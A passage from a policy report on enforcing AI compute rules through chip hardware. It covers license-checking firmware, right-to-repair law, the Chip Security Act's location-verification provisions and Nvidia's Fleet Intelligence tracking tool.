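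Petrie lists storing up licenses as an attack on his design, but it is also a sensible way for owners to prepare for the issuer closing. An independent company could also hold a final firmware update that removes the license check, and release it if the issuer closed. This wouldn't work for Petrie's security blocks, which need a fresh license whenever the power comes on. Someone would have to keep signing licenses or publish the private key. Publishing it would unlock every chip that relied on the key, including those of the owners the rule was meant to restrict.

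An owner can depend on a key holder even without licenses. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor might have to install a firmware update about every three months, and block the accelerator if it did not get one.

### Security research and modified firmware

Independent researchers often find flaws by taking products apart. If each attempt destroyed a $30,000 accelerator, 20 attempts would cost $600,000. O'Gara and colleagues expect that some tests of tamper protection will be difficult without the chip designers' help. They suggest starting with FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Tests on FPGAs would show whether a method works in principle but would not reveal mistakes in Nvidia's version.

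Petrie wants researchers with no ties to the chipmaker to attack the design before release, because the chipmaker may care more about keeping costs low and customers happy. Independent research is also harder to manage here than with ordinary security products, because some owners will want to keep a published flaw that unlocks their accelerators, whereas a bank will want to fix a published flaw in its software.

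The H100 already has secure boot, according to an Nvidia document that Petrie quotes, so buyers cannot install their own firmware. This weakens the complaint that compute rules would take away control of firmware. Secure boot now mainly protects owners from intruders, though, while a compute rule would use the same check to restrict them. Owners would lose the most after the chipmaker stopped supporting an old model, because they could not fix a faulty rule or hire someone else to fix it.

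### What American law protects

In *Fighting for the Right to Repair*, published in Communications of the ACM, legal scholar Aaron Perzanowski traces the demand for repair laws to consumers' gradual loss of property rights. American law now restores some of those rights, but mostly for consumer products, vehicles and farm equipment.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, which can include firmware, and bans the sale of tools designed to do so. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. The October 2024 exemptions allow owners to bypass locks to repair consumer devices, vehicles, medical equipment and food machines in shops and restaurants. Repair groups also asked for an exemption for business IT equipment but did not get one. The exemptions last until October 2027, and the Copyright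 Office has opened its next round, according to Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026).

A data center that bypassed a faulty license check could break federal law even if it copied no software. The result might depend on the court, because one federal appeals court required a connection between bypassing a lock and infringing copyright in 2004, and another rejected that requirement in 2010. If the lock was part of the arithmetic circuits and protected no software, the law might not apply. An exemption for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices would probably cover a researcher who had bought an accelerator, but it does not cover distributing a tool that unlocks other people's chips.

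State repair laws generally require manufacturers to provide parts, tools and instructions. Eight states had passed them by September 2026, according to Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026), but nobody had enforced them before the Colorado lawsuit. It is therefore still unclear how courts will interpret them. Tech Care Association also reports new laws in Texas, Connecticut and Kansas.

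Oregon and Colorado restrict parts pairing, in which a manufacturer programs a device to reject or limit parts it has not approved. O'Gara and colleagues recommend a form of pairing for AI hardware, to stop people from taking accelerators apart and rebuilding them in forbidden configurations. Oregon's ban covers consumer electronics and would probably not affect their proposal, but Colorado's law is broader and could conflict with it.

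Colorado's law also appears to cover servers. A 2026 bill, SB 26-090, would have exempted IT equipment for critical infrastructure, a federal category that includes communications, banking and water systems. Its sponsor, Senator Marc Snyder, said every other state with a similar law had this exemption, according to Colorado Politics' *Proposal exempting some IT equipment from Colorado’s ‘right to repair’ law fails* (2026). The state senate passed the bill 23 to 13, but a House committee rejected it 7 to 4, according to KUNC's *State lawmakers stand up for Colorado’s landmark Right to Repair consumer protections* (2026).

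Minnesota's law covers many products sold to businesses but has the exemption that Colorado rejected, so an accelerator in a Minnesota data center might fall outside the law if it served a bank or a telephone company. New York's law excludes products sold under business contracts, and California's and Oregon's laws mainly cover consumer products.

The debate in Colorado shows how hard it is to draw such a boundary. Jake Blough, a retired IT repairman, told legislators that water departments and bookstores use the same routers and servers. He argued that the exemption could stop a school from repairing its own servers. IBM and Cisco supported the bill, and IBM told WIRED, in a report reposted by SoylentNews, that repair laws should apply only to consumer devices. Bresee (2026), writing on behalf of an electrical manufacturers' association, argued in *‘Right to repair’ makes sense for Colorado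 consumers* that a bad repair or firmware change could expose an electrical substation to attack. Representative Brianna Titone replied that the companies wanted to protect their profitable repair business.

Even Colorado's law would be a weak basis for removing a compute rule from a chip. Repair laws are about getting a product working again, and an accelerator that stops at its limit is working as designed. If Congress required the limit, federal law would override any state law that conflicted with it.

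In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, Illinois and Minnesota sued the tractor maker Deere under antitrust law. They alleged that Deere forced farmers to pay more and wait longer for repairs by giving full repair software only to its own dealers. Farmers had already brought a class action, and in 2023 a federal judge refused Deere's request to end it early. A data center could make a similar claim if a chipmaker kept competitors from repairing sealed accelerators and charged high prices. A court might then order the chipmaker to share its repair tools, but that order would not require the chipmaker to give owners the keys that control a government-imposed rule.

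Lexmark sold some printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. A microchip in each cartridge prevented refills, but other companies bypassed it and resold the cartridges. Lexmark sued one of them, Impression Products, for patent infringement. In 2017 the US Supreme Court ruled that once a company sells a product, it can no longer use its patents to control that item, even if the buyer agreed to restrictions or the sale took place abroad. Lexmark could still enforce the contract against its original customers.

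Similarly, Nvidia could not use its patents to stop someone from reselling an accelerator it had sold. But the ruling did not require Lexmark to make refilled cartridges work, and it would not require anyone to issue a license for a used accelerator. It also does not affect export controls, so a sale that infringes no patent could still be illegal.

### Which complaints the replies answer

Supporters of chip rules often reply that only data-center accelerators would need them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the draft Chip Security Act excludes consumer hardware. This exclusion would protect most of the people Schoen had in mind, but not a university that owns a small cluster of data-center chips. The rules could also expand to cover consumer hardware. O'Gara and colleagues cite 2023 reports of factories converting gaming cards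 for AI data centers, and Rohlf argues that if any sufficiently powerful GPU lacks the lock, evaders will use that one.

A second suggestion is to share the keys. Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012), by Cory Doctorow, contrasts security chips that let the manufacturer decide whose software the computer will trust with chips that let the owner decide. The second kind protects owners from hidden changes, but an accelerator's owner who could choose the keys for a compute rule could also override that rule.

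Updates could instead require two signatures, one of them the owner's. The regulator could then not tighten the rule without the owner's consent, but the owner could also block an update that closes a loophole. It may be more practical to separate the rule from the rest of the firmware and let owners modify everything else, if the chipmaker can keep those changes from affecting the rule.

Software controlled by the chip's owner can be useful for reporting. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* distinguishes optional features controlled by the user from a switch built into the chip. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports location checks, says the software for them would be under the owner's control and could not disable a chip. This addresses the objection about owner control, but it means the software cannot enforce the rules.

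#### Guaranteed performance without a license

Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline set of permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip with an expired license could still do certain kinds of work that nobody could later forbid. It might run at full speed in a small cluster with slow outside links, or run AI models that the authorities had approved. The table compares these two options with RAND's example of an unlicensed chip that runs at 1 percent of its normal speed.

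| Fallback | University with 64 chips | Cloud company with 32,000 chips | Foreign state with 32,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of normal speed | Less computing power than one normal chip | As much as 320 normal chips | A 90-day training run takes almost 25 years |
| Full speed in clusters of up to 64 | No loss | 500 separate clusters, suitable for most smaller jobs | The same 500 clusters, which could run finished models for the military |
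| Approved models only | New research stops | Some customer services continue | Only the approved models run |

The small-cluster option suits the university best. At the speed assumed earlier, 64 chips perform about 8 × 10^23 operations a year, a twelfth of the EU's threshold. For the foreign state, the outcome depends largely on the speed of the links outside each cluster, because low-communication training could use several clusters together to train one model.

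A guaranteed baseline also limits what a regulator can correct later, because owners would have little reason to accept a stricter one. A mistake in the baseline could therefore be permanent. Petrie and colleagues warn of a similar risk in approving a model irrevocably, since people may discover its dangers only after release.

#### Repair, appeal and publication

Letting authorized technicians open an enclosure without disabling the accelerator would answer the practical complaint about repair. Cloud companies could train their own staff, and a university might share a repair center with other institutions. But a technician could help an owner tamper with the chip, so a regulator would have to supervise the work. This is a particular problem if the owner is a foreign state that employs the technicians. The chipmaker also shouldn't be the only company that can authorize technicians, because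 owners could then face the costs and delays alleged in the Deere case.

A right of appeal would help an owner if the issuer wrongly refused a license. CSIS reports that the draft Chip Security Act would prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process. But if an appeal takes six months and the chip has licenses for only 60 days, the owner could win after four months without a working chip. If the chip instead runs at full speed during the appeal, 32,000 chips could complete a forbidden 90-day run. The small-cluster fallback would be a reasonable compromise for a university, but a cloud company could still lose customers who need larger clusters.

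Publishing the design would let owners and researchers look for hidden functions, including ones that favored the chipmaker, but it would not give owners any say over the rule. That lack of control matters most to foreign governments, which may worry less about a secret switch than about an open one that Washington controls. CSIS compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of concerns about American control through its software.

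Petrie and colleagues note that this dependence would be reduced if any one of several governments could issue licenses. A country could then keep its chips running even if the United States refused to renew their licenses. But the United States would have to accept that work it considered dangerous could be licensed by another government, and a buyer that rejected any outside control could still buy other chips. CSIS expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to benefit if customers come to see American chips as less neutral.

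## What governments and chipmakers have proposed, adopted and refused

In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who had been a particle physicist and had designed chips, proposed a bill to combine reporting with enforcement inside the chip. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), it would have given the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring exported AI chips to show that they were where their export licenses allowed, and preventing chips without a valid license from starting. Congress has since come close to requiring the location check, but it has dropped the requirement that unlicensed chips not start.

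### Foster's plan

In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk he gave after introducing the bill, Foster explains how both parts would work. For the location check, a trusted device in the data center sends each GPU a random challenge, which the GPU signs with its built-in secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 microseconds, the GPU is no more than a mile away. Foster thinks a locked-down iPhone could serve as the trusted device, because satellites can establish its position and it could check 100,000 GPUs one at a time.

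Using a more distant server locates a chip much less precisely. Tim Fist, a former engineer who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters to expect to learn only which country the chip is in. He thought even this would help the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had no way to tell which exported chips to investigate.

The lock is a form of offline licensing in which the owner would renew each chip's license about every six months, and the chip would check the license against a protected timer whenever it started. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles instead, but Foster says that Nvidia's GPU modules already include a suitable timer. He is less sure about secure boot, because Nvidia's public manuals seemed to him inconsistent about whether a debugging mode can bypass it. He wants exported chips to have no such mode.

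A six-month license could expire too late to stop forbidden training. A cluster of 32,000 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 90 days, so a developer who had just renewed could finish before a refusal took effect. The interval is better suited to eventually disabling stolen chips.

Foster expects operators of large clusters to have to report what they do with them, even under a licensing system. If a company refused, the issuer could confront it when its license came up for renewal. Like the licenses in CNAS's January 2024 report, his would therefore partly enforce a reporting duty.

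Foster also wants several democracies to share control. In his example, six countries each have a key and any four can issue a license, so it takes three refusals to block one. He hopes this would force governments to negotiate the conditions for running advanced chips, and give international AI safety conferences something concrete to decide.

### How the lock dropped out of the bill

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 8, 2025. A week later, eight House members from both parties introduced a similar bill, which Representative Bill Foster helped lead. Both bills would require location checks on exported chips. Beyond that, the Senate bill would only require the Commerce Department to study other options, including ways to verify a chip's workload and change how an illegally acquired chip functions.

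Foster called the licensing part "a study but not a mandate". The Senate text went a little further. It would have obliged the department to require any additional mechanism it judged appropriate, so the study could have led to a compulsory lock without another vote in Congress.

A House committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). On June 28 Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who introduced the House bill, offered a longer text for the annual defense bill. The table compares that text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), with the original Senate bill.

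| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | A reliable way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted methods | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | Site audits, statements from a trusted company, timed signals, or another method the department accepts |
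| Later studies | Must cover workload checks and changing the function of illegally acquired chips | Mention neither |
| If a study favors another mechanism | The department must require it | The department may require it |

The June text states that it does not direct the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". But it does not forbid such a requirement. The department could still study any method of preventing unauthorized use and later require improved mechanisms, so it might claim the power to demand a license check. A chipmaker would probably challenge that in court. CSIS had described a draft that prohibited features able to disable a chip without due process, but the June text contains no such prohibition.

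The amendment provides for several kinds of location check that inform an outsider. It does not require the private kind that Petrie and colleagues described, in which the chip times its own signals.

The department could also keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Inspectors could then choose chips from that record at random, although the amendment exempts chips in the United States. Officials could not tell from a chip's location what it was running, and this law would not restrict which models a company trained in an approved data center.

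### Objections from China, Nvidia and the industry

In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20, the chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* links their concern to the tracking bill. In its July AI Action Plan, the White House had also recommended exploring location checks.

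Nvidia replied in August that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and never should, arguing that such features would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. As Transformer points out, the Chip Security Act doesn't require either feature, and a timed signal can check a chip's location without them. But foreign customers may worry as much about their chips being tracked as about their chips being switched off.

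The industry objected to tracking requirements as well as kill switches. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, and other trade groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill, calling its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

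There was already some evidence against this. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters in 2025 that Google tracked the location of AI chips across its own data centers for security. Researchers had also demonstrated timed location checks on H100s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that Nvidia might need six months and less than $1 million for the firmware update. It also expected a worldwide system to need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These are small sums for an industry that sells single chips for $30,000. The estimates don't cover how well the system would withstand determined smugglers.

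Foster says Nvidia privately agreed that the measures were possible. He recalled in November 2026 that its representatives had responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Foster supports the bill, so he is not a neutral witness, but by then Nvidia was promoting a tool to help customers locate their chips.

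Some critics oppose the bill on security grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares it to the Clipper chip, in which an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in 1994. It also casts doubt on whether location checks would be reliable on a large scale. The Clipper comparison seems to fit a remote off-switch better than a timed signal, which gives outsiders no access to the customer's data and no command that stops the chip. But any new software that answers outside messages can contain mistakes.

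### A draft rule with a lock and a monitor

In early 2026, the US government briefly considered combining monitoring with enforcement. Under a draft export rule seen by Reuters, even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips might need a license. According to The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, an exemption would require the exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD, to monitor the chips and the buyer to use software that prevented the chips from joining others in a cluster.

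The software would have worked much like the fixed set that the Commerce Department described in 2023, but with a larger group of chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10^25 operations and almost eight years to perform 10^26. Newer chips would be faster. Because low-communication training can combine separate sites, the rule's effectiveness would also have depended on how completely the software blocked links between exempt installations.

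The monitoring could have made up for a weakness of silent caps, because the exporter might have noticed if a buyer removed the software and linked two installations. The buyer would have given up some privacy to the exporter, but not necessarily to a government. News reports of the draft do not explain what the exporter would have measured or how it would have protected the software from the buyer.

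The draft set other conditions for larger buyers. Foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments, and installations of up to 200,000 could have required visits from American officials. Above that, the foreign country might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. The draft applied built-in limits only to the smallest sites, perhaps because officials could not visit them all.

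Saif Khan, a national security official under President Biden, thought the rule could help against smuggling but objected that it applied to the whole world. He worried that the administration wanted bargaining power over its allies. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules, but said they would not resemble Biden's AI Diffusion Rule.

The draft disappeared from the government's regulatory tracking system later in March without explanation. An official told Reuters that it had never been more than an early draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of what officials thought of the clustering lock, especially since most of the controversy concerned the investments.

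### Nvidia's own tracking system

Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for monitoring GPUs. Customers install an open-source program on their servers that reads measurements from the GPUs and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service. The tool can also use attestation to confirm that Blackwell and Vera Rubin hardware and its configuration are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It supports H100s too, but without attestation.

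In November 2026 Nvidia began to require Fleet Intelligence, previously optional, from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30 Nvidia announced a broader requirement for certain foreign cloud companies that specialize in AI. They must use the tool so that the Bureau of Industry and Security can audit which chips they have and where, and Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

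The tool collects telemetry and does not block any use of the chips. If a customer stopped running it, the customer's chips would keep working, although Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell that customer more. Nvidia had not announced a deadline for adopting the tool or a penalty for refusing it.

It is also unclear how much Nvidia learns from the measurements. They go to a service that Nvidia runs, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company does not automatically receive every customer's location data. Nvidia may be hosting some information without using it, but customers have to trust the company on this or rely on what an auditor could demand from it.

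Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist, including chips not made by Nvidia. A smuggler has no reason to install the program, so it is more useful for clearing honest customers than for finding missing chips. An auditor who knew how many chips Nvidia had sold to each company could at least look for those that did not appear in the program's data.

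### The defense bill of December 2026

Nvidia made its announcement under heavy political pressure. U.S. authorities were criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips, over suspected smuggling to China, and members of Congress wanted to know what Nvidia had known. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. According to Infobae, Foster told MIT Technology Review that the affair had increased support for location checks among his colleagues.

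Congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the Chip Security Act in the final defense bill. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on December 3, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. People familiar with the negotiations said the text had changed little. The act would require either location tracking or monitoring of a company's inventory, so a chip might not have to send any signal.

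The act had not passed by then. The House had approved its own defense bill in July by only 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, and both chambers still had to vote on the negotiated version. However, Congress has passed a defense policy bill every year for half a century, and The Business Times reported that the agreement greatly increased the act's chances of becoming law.

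Foster plans to return to the lock in 2027. He has announced a proposal that would require licenses to operate advanced chips, and each chip would check its license before it could connect. From January, his fellow Democrats will have majorities in both chambers, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Foster should find it easier to get a hearing, but he would still need Republican votes in the Senate, where it usually takes 60 to end debate on a bill. He would have to persuade the Republicans who supported location checks to accept a lock as well.

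### Why reporting has advanced further

Several reasons appear in the public record. The bill's supporters mainly wanted to stop smuggling, and officials lacked basic information about where exported chips were. Location checks also needed less new technology, because Nvidia's chips already contained the necessary keys. Reuters described Foster's lock as technically more complex, and Foster had unanswered questions about secure boot. Nvidia also publicly rejected kill switches.

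Foster also says that scientists he knows abroad distrust the American government, and he does not expect other democracies to let a US president alone decide who may run chips. A location check doesn't require governments to decide who holds the licensing keys.

Other explanations are plausible but harder to document. Congress may have added the clause on kill switches to reassure chipmakers and foreign buyers, but the text includes no reason for it. Legislators may also have preferred a system whose mistakes are easier to correct. If a location check fails, an official can ask the company what happened, and the June text allows time to repair the mechanism before anyone must report a problem. A lock that failed could stop a customer's work before anyone could ask about the fault or repair it.

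Reporting is also useful before everyone adopts it. If half the exported chips report their location, officials can concentrate on the other half. But a developer can avoid a license requirement built into only half the chips by buying or smuggling the others. This difference may have mattered to a government facing millions of chips already in use.

The chipmakers' association opposed tracking chips as well as enforcing rules inside them. When Congress was about to impose a tracking system, Nvidia accepted one that it runs itself for selected customers. Most of the progress so far has been on reporting where chips are and who has them. Congress dropped workload verification from the studies listed in the Chip Security Act, along with the proposal to alter smuggled chips, so the June text provides for neither recording training runs nor blocking them.
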